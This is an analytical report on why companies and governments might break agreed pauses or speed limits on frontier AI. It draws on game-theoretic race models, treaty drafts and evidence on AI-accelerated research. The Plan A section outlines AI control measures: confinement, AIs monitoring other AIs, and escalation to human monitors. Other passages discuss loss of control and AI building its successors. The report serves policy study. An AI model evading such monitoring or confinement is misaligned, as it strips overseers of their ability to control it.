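# Why Firms and States Might Break a Hold on Frontier AI Capability

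## What a capability hold is and what counts as breaking it

A capability hold is a commitment by AI companies or governments to keep frontier AI, the most capable systems that exist at a given time, at or near a stated level for a while. It can be a pause, which stops development of more capable systems, or a speed limit, which slows it. Under either kind of hold, people can keep using AI, companies can keep selling the systems they have, and safety research continues.

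The usual purpose of a hold is to buy time for alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to do what their makers intend. There may be a level between present systems and superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work) at which AI can do much of the alignment research itself but cannot yet cause a catastrophe that people couldn't stop. Ideally, the hold would come at that level, giving researchers very capable assistants and some years to use them.

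### Plan A

The most detailed proposal of this kind is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. Its six authors include Thomas Larsen and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (Axios, *First look*, 2026). In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI progress at the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume it in 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

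Plan A contains both kinds of hold. Before the pause, the two governments impose a speed limit, a ceiling on capability that they raise together at the same rate. Existing companies still train and sell models, but in data centers that the other country's auditors can inspect.

Plan A stops at top-human level because systems at that level are close enough to current ones that current alignment methods might more or less work on them, according to *Introducing Plan A* by Scott Alexander (2026), who wrote a little of the scenario. If those methods fail, the plan falls back on control. The AIs stay inside data centers they cannot escape, AIs from other companies and countries watch everything they do, and anything suspicious goes to human monitors. Alexander grants that these measures would not contain a superintelligence, which is why the plan stops short of one. The AIs would first help make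 AIs that people can trust with alignment research. The plan then puts tens of billions of researcher-years into alignment.

Some researchers would stop much earlier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft US-China treaty that would halt progress before AI can automate AI research at all. The researchers doubt that early human-level systems could solve alignment quickly, or that people could be confident of controlling them. More capable systems would have a better chance of solving alignment, but building them means taking on more of the risk that the hold exists to avoid.

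Alexander names the collapse of the deal as the biggest risk of going too slowly. Plan A is therefore meant to finish its work within a decade or two, on the assumption that no agreement between rivals lasts much longer.

Both schemes are proposals, and no binding international hold exists as of early December 2026. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the September summit between the US and Chinese presidents produced a channel for AI incidents and a plan for further talks. The November understanding described in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) sets no limit on capability.

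### Five ways a hold can end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons for leaving such an agreement: it has achieved its purpose, or a party wants to leave even though it has not. A finer division helps explain why parties break holds.

In a secret breakout, a party claims to comply while it advances, hoping to gain a usable lead before the other side can respond. In an open withdrawal, it announces that it is leaving. In a reinterpretation, it stays in but advances under a reading of the terms that the other parties would reject. A hold can also end in two ways that the parties chose in advance: scheduled expiry, when the term runs out, and agreed release, when they jointly decide that the conditions for advancing have been met.

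This report covers breakout, withdrawal and reinterpretation because in each of them one party ends the restraint without the consent of the others. A party that withdraws with the required notice has not, strictly speaking, committed a breach, but it still ends the hold, often for the same reasons that would drive a breach.

Withdrawal terms can differ widely. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date and requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable. Finke recommends only four months' notice. He considers how long members could safely stay bound if a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips to compete, and bases his figure on the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far, which took about four months. Both proposals would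 let a state leave over "extraordinary events", a phrase from older arms treaties, and a state that wants to leave quickly may well decide for itself which events qualify.

An expiry date affects behavior long before it arrives. Finke points out that developers who expect no renewal can spend the remaining time preparing to move fast. His own scheme lasts five years, during which a new organization proposes conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties cannot agree on them by the end of the term, they may extend it for two years or let the agreement end. Plan A's restart in 2040 is closer to an agreed release than to an expiry. Alexander treats the year as a guess about when AIs will be trustworthy, and says that if those AIs then need until 2100 to be sure about superintelligence, they should have that time.

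Reinterpretation is harder to recognize, since the party doing it may sincerely believe it is complying. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that the plan lacks real procedures for making decisions. It considers what happens when developers come close to continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning on the job after release. The economic value would be huge, but the safety checks rest on studying a model before release, and any covert project would benefit from the discovery too. Two governments could read the same agreement, reach opposite conclusions about whether it allows the work, and each accuse the other of bad faith.

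### More productive agents, no new model

Suppose a lab under a hold trains no models. It gives its existing AI agents better instructions and tools, has them check one another's work, and runs more copies. A year later, the agents do several times as much research as before. Has the lab broken the hold?

Getting better results from an existing model without further training apparently does not break a hold as defined in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The draft defines a training run as a computation that changes a model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, and it excludes prompting from its definition of frontier methods. But it also has an article restricting research, and the commentary on that article includes better algorithms for inference (running a finished model) among the advances that a ban must cover. According to another note, a new way of prompting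 could make an old model perform much better, which might be grounds for tightening the limits. The draft seems to allow many of the individual steps even though the gains they could lead to are a concern.

They also concede that inspectors would struggle to check that an existing model is not doing dangerous work, such as research toward superintelligence, which is much harder than checking whether somebody is creating a new model. In August 2025 they could leave this problem for later because AI systems did not obviously seem capable enough for it to matter. That reason is weaker now. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies said in a signed letter, as the think tank IFP summarizes it, that those companies were close to fully automating AI research and development.

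Whether a lab has broken a hold depends on what the hold measures. If it limits capability, it should measure the whole system, including the model's tools and instructions. If agents can do research they could not do before, the frontier has moved, even if no parameter changed. A lab that hides this gain to get ahead is attempting a breakout. A lab that discloses it but argues that it falls outside the hold's definition of training is reinterpreting the terms. If the other parties examine the same facts and consent, the change is an agreed release.

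What the agents are working on also matters. Plan A's pause exists so that large numbers of AIs can do alignment research, and making them better at it serves the purpose of the hold. The same agents could instead design better training methods that the lab doesn't use during the hold. The frontier would not advance that year, but the lab would need much less time to reach the next level once it restarted. I would call that preparation for a breakout, and a hold that counted only training computation would miss it.

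Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and Finke notes that no one has yet specified capability levels in a way that would withstand deliberate gaming. Their draft therefore limits computation instead. It prohibits new training runs above 10²⁴ elementary arithmetic operations, slightly below the scale of many near-frontier models of 2025. A fixed cap weakens with time. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so after two years of unrestricted research, a training run under the cap could match one that had once needed nine times as much computation. For this reason the draft also bans the research, which is far harder to police than the number of chips.

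### The four payoffs

Game theory offers a compact way to describe why a party that gains from a hold might break it. A game is a situation in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. In one such game, two countries, a leader in AI and a follower, can each hold or advance. Each country has four possible results: T if it alone advances and the rival does not answer in time, C if both hold, R if both race, and S if it alone holds.

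In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) assigns these results illustrative values that are the same for both countries. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower holds | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader holds** | C, C: 2.5, 2.5 | S, T: 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | T, S: 3.2, 0.6 | R, R: 1.0, 1.0 |

The numbers come from a few assumptions. Each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and the two share control equally unless one of them breaks out. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys all of this is 10 percent if both hold, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and holding costs 0.2. The payoffs follow:

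- T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Gan says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. The figures help readers follow the logic, but they are not evidence of how Washington or Beijing weighs these outcomes.

Suppose that neither country can see what the other is doing. If the follower holds, the leader gets 2.5 by holding and 3.2 by advancing. If the follower advances, the leader gets 0.6 by holding and 1.0 by advancing. The leader does better by advancing in both cases, and the follower reasons the same way. So both advance and get 1.0 each, when each would have got 2.5 if both had held.

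Mutual racing is an equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no party gains by changing only its own. A country that stopped alone would drop from 1.0 to 0.6. Mutual holding without monitoring is not an equilibrium, because either country could gain 0.7 by cheating. Games with the order T > C > R > S are called prisoner's dilemmas. The result depends on that order and on the absence of monitoring. A country that preferred C to T would face a trust dilemma instead, and Gan's full model adds monitoring.

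Three pressures can push a party out of the top left cell. The first is suspicion of the rival. A government that believes the other side is already advancing compares 0.6 for holding with 1.0 for advancing, rather than 2.5 with 3.2, and may break the hold defensively even though it would have liked the hold to last. The second is the expected prize for advancing alone, which sets the gap between T and C. A larger prize makes breaking the hold more tempting. The third is domestic pressure, which the table omits because it treats each country as a single decision-maker. Investors, voters and officials can penalize the people who decide to hold, even where the country as a whole would gain from holding.

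These pressures lead to different kinds of exit. Only a party that expects to stay ahead of the response can reasonably hope for an outcome worth 3.2, and it will want to act in secret, or at least to interpret the terms in a way that delays a dispute. Open withdrawal warns the rival, who can then restart, so the party that leaves should expect something nearer 1.0. That is worse than holding for a country that trusts its rival and values the hold at 2.5. Open withdrawal becomes attractive to a country that fears being left with 0.6, or whose leaders have come to value holding less than racing.

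## Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Because T is higher than C in Gan's example, trust alone cannot maintain the hold. Even a country that fully trusted its rival would do better by cheating, as long as nobody could catch it.

Changing one assumption means the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Gan puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20 percent when one country advances alone. If it is instead 40 percent, the same as when both race, then T, the payoff for advancing alone, becomes 0.6 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 2.2, which is less than the 2.5 that each country gets if both hold. S, the payoff for holding while the other country advances, also falls, to 0.4, because the catastrophe destroys both countries, but S was already the lowest payoff.

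| | Follower holds | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader holds** | C, C: 2.5, 2.5 | S, T: 0.4, 2.2 |
| **Leader advances** | T, S: 2.2, 0.4 | R, R: 1.0, 1.0 |

This is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. Holding together is now an equilibrium, because a country that cheats sees its payoff fall from 2.5 to 2.2. Racing together is still an equilibrium too, because a country that stops alone sees its payoff fall from 1.0 to 0.4. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, the game becomes a trust dilemma when the risk of advancing alone passes 34 percent.

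A country in this position still needs to be fairly confident that its rival will hold. If it puts that probability at q, holding is worth 2.5q + 0.4(1 − q) and advancing is worth 2.2q + 1.0(1 − q), so it should hold only if q is above two-thirds. Inspections that raise q past that point would be enough to keep it in the hold. In the prisoner's dilemma, inspections would not be enough unless detecting a breach also led to a response that made the breach unprofitable.

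Mutual racing is an equilibrium in both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma, so observers can't tell which game the parties are in just by watching them race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the more popular label for the labs' debate over slowing down, but the same behavior would fit a trust dilemma, in which no lab is sure the others will slow down too.

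### Why winning could be bad for the winner

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They start from the premises of people who want to race, such as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. One premise is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, large enough to overcome even a nuclear deterrent. The other is that states understand this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman ask what follows if both premises are true, without defending either, and find three dangers.

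The first danger of racing is war. A nuclear power that sees a rival about to neutralize its deterrent has a reason to attack the rival's data centers and chip factories while it still can, perhaps with cyberweapons or a limited strike. The racing state could escape this danger if its rivals did not understand what was coming, but then they would not be racing and it would have no reason to race either. It could try to hide the project, but that is hard when the project needs so many chips and so much electricity. Its rivals might also decide not to attack because they expected to win the race themselves, but in a race that close the leader has no time to spare for safety. Security good enough to stop rivals from stealing the research and erasing the lead would also give them more reason to attack.

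Another risk is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is in general, but they argue that a system able to defeat every army could also destroy the state that built it. A decisive advantage would probably require very fast progress, because slow progress would give other states time to catch up or interfere. Fast progress leaves little time to work out how to control the system, and a race pulls researchers and chips away from that work.

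The last danger is concentration of power. Whoever ran a controlled superintelligence, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over fellow citizens as the state had over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier. The United States might win a race it entered to protect liberal democracy and lose its own democracy as a result.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that if the three dangers together are more than negligible, both states would prefer that nobody build superintelligence. Each state then ranks mutual restraint (C) above building alone (T), and would build only if it expected the other to.

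This argument depends heavily on the survival premise. A state that cares only about survival gains nothing from dominance except protection from someone else's dominance, and a reliable hold already provides that. Gan's countries, by contrast, value full control at four times survival. If they valued it at only 1.5 times, with the original 20 percent risk, holding would be worth more whatever the rival did (1.375 against 1.2 if the rival held, 0.6 against 0.25 if it advanced). So the argument may not apply to a government that wants supremacy for its own sake.

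The three dangers also differ in how strongly they deter racing. War should worry even a leader who is confident of controlling the system. Concentration of power is a weaker deterrent, because the people deciding whether to race may expect to hold that power themselves, and a one-party state has no liberal democracy to lose.

Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which an informed state builds anyway. The United States believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A state concerned only with survival would therefore build, since that is the smaller risk. But on these figures, a hold could reverse the decision by bringing the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent.

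They infer that verification could be far from perfect, because the confidence a state needs falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. This is not quite right, because the required confidence is (R − S) / ((R − S) + (C − T)), which does not include the gap between C and R. With their illustrative payoffs (C = 10, T = 2, R = 1, S = 0), a state needs only 11 percent confidence, because cheating alone is much worse than complying. In the modified version of Gan's example, it needs 67 percent. If cheating is almost as good as complying, a hold can be fragile even when it is far better than a race for everyone.

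### The risk that leaders believe in

How large does the risk have to be? The 2026 essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, gives a simple answer. If nobody builds superintelligence, everyone gets zero. A state that builds it alone either wins or, with probability p, causes a catastrophe that destroys everyone. Building alone is worse than mutual restraint once p exceeds:

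gain from winning / (gain from winning + loss from catastrophe)

If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 percent. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent. The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued on social media that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", because the side that loses the race loses everything. But the harm from losing doesn't affect the threshold, because a state choosing between C and T isn't worried about a rival's victory. Greater harm from losing makes a state more afraid of holding alone, which widens the gap between R and S.

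The size of the gain is easier to dispute. A commenter on *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* wrote that winning could mean shaping the whole future by one's own values or, for an individual leader, not dying of old age. The author replied that most government decision-makers aren't thinking about life extension, though the heads of AI labs might be.

The essay treats building superintelligence as a single choice, but a party to a capability hold usually faces a smaller one, such as whether to train one model slightly above the ceiling. That step may seem to add only a tiny risk of catastrophe while providing a useful lead. A government could therefore agree that superintelligence is a terrible gamble and still find each step toward it worth taking.

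The main objection to both arguments is that leaders act on the risk they perceive. Katzke and Futerman assume that states are well informed, but a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated is still in a prisoner's dilemma, however great the danger really is.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Whether they face a prisoner's dilemma depends on how the benefit of accelerating compares with the shared harm they expect from a dangerous system. For example, if accelerating alone raises a country's chance of finishing first from 50 to 80 percent, and finishing first is worth 10 more than finishing second, accelerating is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3. If both countries put the harm below 3, they are in a prisoner's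 dilemma. If both put it above 3, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, though mutual acceleration remains one too. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding cumulative existential risk to a race could create conditions for cooperation.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and leave differing perceptions for later work. Gan's numbers show why differing perceptions matter. Suppose the leader believes that advancing alone carries a 40 percent risk, while the follower puts it at 20 percent. The follower expects a payoff of 3.2 from advancing and 2.5 from holding, so it advances. The leader would rather hold, but it can predict that the follower will advance. It then expects 1.0 from advancing and 0.4 from holding, so it advances too. Because one country's doubts about the risk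 are enough to bring back the race, persuading only Washington or only Beijing would achieve very little.

Some evidence suggests that decision-makers take the risk seriously. According to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the risk at 10 percent or more, Sam Altman of OpenAI has called it "not zero", and Xi Jinping has mentioned loss of control in a speech. These statements don't show whether any of them is past the threshold, because that also depends on how they value winning, which they have not said. A leader can also believe that the risk is 10 percent for the industry as a whole but much lower for his own careful project.

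### Earlier models of the race

Formal work on this question began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, with no option to stop. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, which represents how many precautions it takes. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and the project succeeds with a probability equal to that team's safety level. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity between the teams, so for bitter enemies a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

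Less enmity makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, more information about capabilities can also make it more dangerous. In one example, two bitter enemies have capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, so skill can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution. The formulas give a zero chance of disaster if neither team knows even its own capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both capabilities.

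With private information, a team takes large risks only if it knows it is weak, and a weak team wins only when its rival is weak too. With full information, a strong team also takes risks whenever its rival is close behind, which happens more often than both teams being weak. Full information is therefore more dangerous in this case, but it can be safer than private information when the rivalry is milder.

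*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. Luck plays a part in its model, and "decisiveness" measures how much a small lead improves the odds of winning. Races are usually more dangerous when decisiveness is high, because cutting corners on safety then does more to improve a state's chance of winning. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. The harm from learning the race is close outweighs the benefit of learning it is not only when decisiveness is high. Otherwise, the race is safer when states know their rival's capability as well as their own than when they know only their own.

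Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their long-range missile force, and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, so the country built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles to its own 40, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Accurate information might have prevented some of that buildup. In the case of Sputnik, accurate information sped up the race. The launch showed the United States that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and Washington accelerated a satellite program that had been a low priority. These cases make the mechanism plausible, but they don't test it, since the researchers chose one case for each combination of gap and information.

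The result means that inspections during a hold carry some risk. They reassure each side that the other is complying, but they may also reveal that the two are almost level. If the hold then collapsed and the race was highly decisive, both sides would know they had a strong reason to cut corners.

### Four worlds

Armstrong and colleagues treated catastrophe as no worse than defeat by a bitter enemy, so the fear of catastrophe could never outweigh the fear of losing to one. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, remove that limit. They also replace the sliding scale of precautions with a choice between racing and pausing. Whether a pause is in a state's interest then depends on four quantities:

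- The **capability gap**, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and economic size. It is zero when the two states are level.
- The **winner's advantage**, W, is how much a state loses by coming second in a safe race. At 0 it loses nothing. At 1 the winner takes everything.
- The **cost of losing control**, L, falls on both states. A safe win is worth 1, so L = 3 makes a catastrophe three times as bad as a safe win is good.
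- **Technological uncertainty**, σ, stands for doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. In the formulas somebody always does build it, so σ really measures how much luck decides the winner. It is the inverse of decisiveness in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a pausing state takes every precaution and carries no risk of catastrophe, while a racing state carries a 15 percent risk if it wins. They base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. In an older survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 percent. Typical estimates for extinction alone are around 5 percent. Fifteen percent is a reasonable number to try, but the surveys measured expectations about AI overall, not how much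 danger racing adds. Assuming zero risk for pausing is also generous.

Racing gives a state a boost of B = 0.15/σ over a rival that pauses. Let Q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. If the rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when:

L ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × Q − 1

If the rival races, the state should still pause when:

L ≥ (0.85 × W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × Q − 1

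Each state has its own pair of thresholds, because Q is small for the leader and large for the follower. These thresholds produce four worlds. In Preemption, the only equilibrium is a race. In Trust, there are two equilibria, one where both states pause and one where both race, as in the trust dilemma. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races. In Safe Harmony, the only equilibrium is for both to pause. Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma, but also cases where only the follower is determined to race and the leader has to respond.

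The thresholds give the following ranges of L when the winner takes everything (W = 1) and luck plays a small part (σ = 0.1).

| Capability gap | Preemption | Subversion | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.6 | none | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | none | 2.8 to 4.3 | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | none | above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | none | below 3.9 | none | above 3.9 |

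When two states are nearly level, each has a reason to race before the other does, because a small burst of speed can decide who wins. If they are level and only one races, it wins 82 percent of the time and the one that pauses wins 18 percent. With a gap of 0.3, the leader still wins 82 percent of the time if it alone pauses, so it can be careful.

The range for Preemption is widest slightly away from parity, at a gap of about 0.13, where it reaches L = 3.1. At that gap, the follower is far enough behind to want to gamble but still too close for the leader to ignore. At exact parity, mutual pausing becomes stable at a fairly low L, but only if the states trust each other. Without that trust, they would need to fear catastrophe almost nine times as much as they value victory before they paused.

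A smaller prize (W) or more luck (σ) moves states out of Preemption. At parity, lowering W from 1 to 0.7 cuts Preemption's upper limit from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling σ from 0.1 to 0.2 has about the same effect, and it also lowers the point at which Safe Harmony begins from 8.9 to 2.2. With that much luck involved, neither state can be confident that a sprint would win.

The other way out is a higher L, and Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' perception of it is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, the declaration on frontier AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the government safety institutes that followed. These show growing concern, but a government gives up little by signing a declaration, and none of these steps required one to give up any capability. They are therefore weak evidence about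 whether perceived L has crossed a threshold. The model also uses a single L for both states, and Roussel and colleagues, like Abraham and colleagues, leave differing beliefs for future work.

### Should the follower pause first?

*Pause from behind*, a forum post that imagines two states racing to superintelligence, argues that under certain conditions the follower's best move is to stop and prove that it has stopped. The leader no longer has a competitor to stay ahead of, so it pauses too and uses the time to make its system safer. The follower gives up an unlikely victory for a better chance of surviving.

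Roussel and colleagues' formulas support this in part of the Preemption world. With a gap of 0.2 and L = 1, the leader races if the follower races and pauses if the follower pauses. The follower gets −0.05 if both race and 0.12 if both pause, so it gains by pausing if it can move first and the leader can see its move.

Once the leader has stopped, however, the follower would get 0.26 by resuming alone, more than twice what it gets by staying paused. Because the leader can foresee this, it will pause only if it can check that the follower has not secretly resumed, or if the follower has given up something it would need to resume quickly, such as its chips.

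In Subversion the argument fails altogether. With a gap of 0.3 and L = 2, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, so the follower's pause does not make the leader more cautious. The follower gets 0.05 by pausing and 0.10 by racing. A follower that is almost certain to lose may still race, because racing increases its small chance of winning several-fold, and in this model its recklessness is dangerous only if it wins.

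In the model, somebody still builds superintelligence after a mutual pause, and at W = 1 the loser gets nothing from it. With W = 0.7 and the same gap, the follower would pause once L passed 2.5, instead of 3.9.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of when states deploy risky technologies, reaches a similar conclusion. A follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A capable and very hostile follower cuts corners to get ahead. So the follower most likely to pause first is a weak or friendly one, which was not the leader's main reason to race. *Pause from behind* makes an argument that its author mostly disowned in May 2026, on the grounds that progress might not be smooth enough for it to work and that a short pause would probably not solve alignment.

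## How large the prize for breaking a hold could be

In models of the AI race, the value of winning is assumed. The actual gain a party could make by breaking a hold depends on which prize it seeks.

The largest prize is a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a lead big enough to bring "complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry on the EA Forum, notes that dominating the world may take much more than being able to threaten it with destruction, because the winner may also have to withstand every later attack.

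Most of what a party could win is smaller than a decisive advantage. A technical lead, which means having the best model for a while, tempts labs because it can attract researchers and customers. A military edge, such as better tools for breaking into an enemy's networks, tempts defense ministries even if the enemy can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A commercial windfall tempts companies and their investors. A decisive advantage matters most to heads of government, who may want it or fear a rival getting it.

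### The commercial prize

In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market exceeded $30 trillion. That is about a quarter of world GDP, according to *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'* (Nolan 2026). A total addressable market is the yearly revenue a company would have if it made every possible sale. Anthropic reportedly counted all the work that AI models could do, so the figure is weak evidence of what it expects to earn.

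Anthropic's actual revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year at the end of July, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Wang's *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* reports that the company projects $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. Even the top of that range would be less than 1 percent of $30 trillion.

Only part of that revenue would be at stake in a hold, because companies could keep selling the models they have. A company that breaks the hold gains only the extra sales that a better model brings. If it does so secretly, it can't make many of those sales, because a visibly better product would reveal the breach. The commercial prize is therefore mainly a reason to withdraw openly, or to find a reading of the terms that allows the company to sell the new model.

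The commercial and strategic prizes do overlap in one area, recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing for its planned share sale, concludes that this is Anthropic's core business plan. By his reading, the company also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. If so, a company might pursue the most dangerous kind of research for ordinary business reasons, even if it doesn't seek to dominate anyone.

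### How a breach could win everything

The argument that a breach could bring a decisive advantage has five premises, and it fails if any one of them is false:

1. The breach gives the party that breaks the hold a lead.
2. AI that does AI research widens the lead.
3. The lead becomes military or economic dominance before rivals react.
4. The party keeps control of its own AI.
5. Rivals cannot sabotage the project in time.

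A party that advances while everyone else stands still should eventually be ahead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous" for this reason. This argument fits a leader better than a follower, which first has to close the existing gap using whatever chips it can hide.

The AI gap between the United States and China is small on public measures. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that Chinese models trailed by 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the preceding year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent by October, though its publisher, China Daily, is a state newspaper. But in late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed,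 2026) said the lag could be up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

These figures don't necessarily conflict, because a few points on a benchmark can take many months to make up. They also depend on which models outsiders can test. Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release in April 2026 (Goldstein 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*), so comparisons of public models may understate the American lead. Goldstein thinks this lead could be short-lived, because it rests mainly on better access to computing power.

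A leader would also have to stay ahead of many rivals at once. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three frontier companies in the United States with dozens of strong ones in China. Any of these rivals might steal the new model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level protects a project from a capable state's highest-priority operations. In 2025, AI companies were generally at level two or three.

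### How much AI speeds up AI research

A lead of a few months would matter more if AI made research much faster. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In March it asked 130 research staff to compare their output using Mythos Preview with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

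The company also gives each new model the same task of speeding up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, so it doesn't mean that real training runs became 52 times as fast.

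If progress as a whole were four times as fast, six months of secret work would be worth two years at the old pace. But the staff were estimating their own output, and a lab's progress also depends on work that AI hasn't sped up. If AI does 80 percent of the work ten times as fast and the other 20 percent takes as long as before, the whole job takes 28 percent of the original time, and the lab moves about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the lab could move only five times as fast. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it, because people now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

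Judgment about what to try next is another limit. Anthropic asked its models to suggest the next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path. A separate Claude, which could see how each session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64 percent of the time. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

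It is still unclear whether faster research leads to an ever-growing lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the skeptical view that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. Better algorithms might avoid those diminishing returns, since each new model could find more of them. Faster research also widens a lead only if rivals can't speed up in the same way. Under a hold, the other parties keep the AI systems they already had, so they could resume their research with much of the same help.

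### From a lead to dominance

Aschenbrenner makes the case for dominance in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, and suggests that only nuclear weapons may have given a military advantage comparable to AI's. AI could plausibly give such an advantage by helping to locate an enemy's missiles and submarines so that they could be destroyed before launch. It could also attack computer networks. Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks.

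Katzke and Futerman argue that any such route needs a sudden jump in military capability, since rivals could keep pace with gradual progress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the difficulty with numbered levels of AI capability. An AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but be unable to dominate one at level 29. A party could therefore stay ahead at every step without ever leading by enough to dominate its rivals.

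Factories may also be slower to improve than software. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Dafoe, who expect military strength to depend largely on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones. A country with much better AI would still have to build them. Anthropic likewise doesn't expect recursive self-improvement alone to change industrial production immediately.

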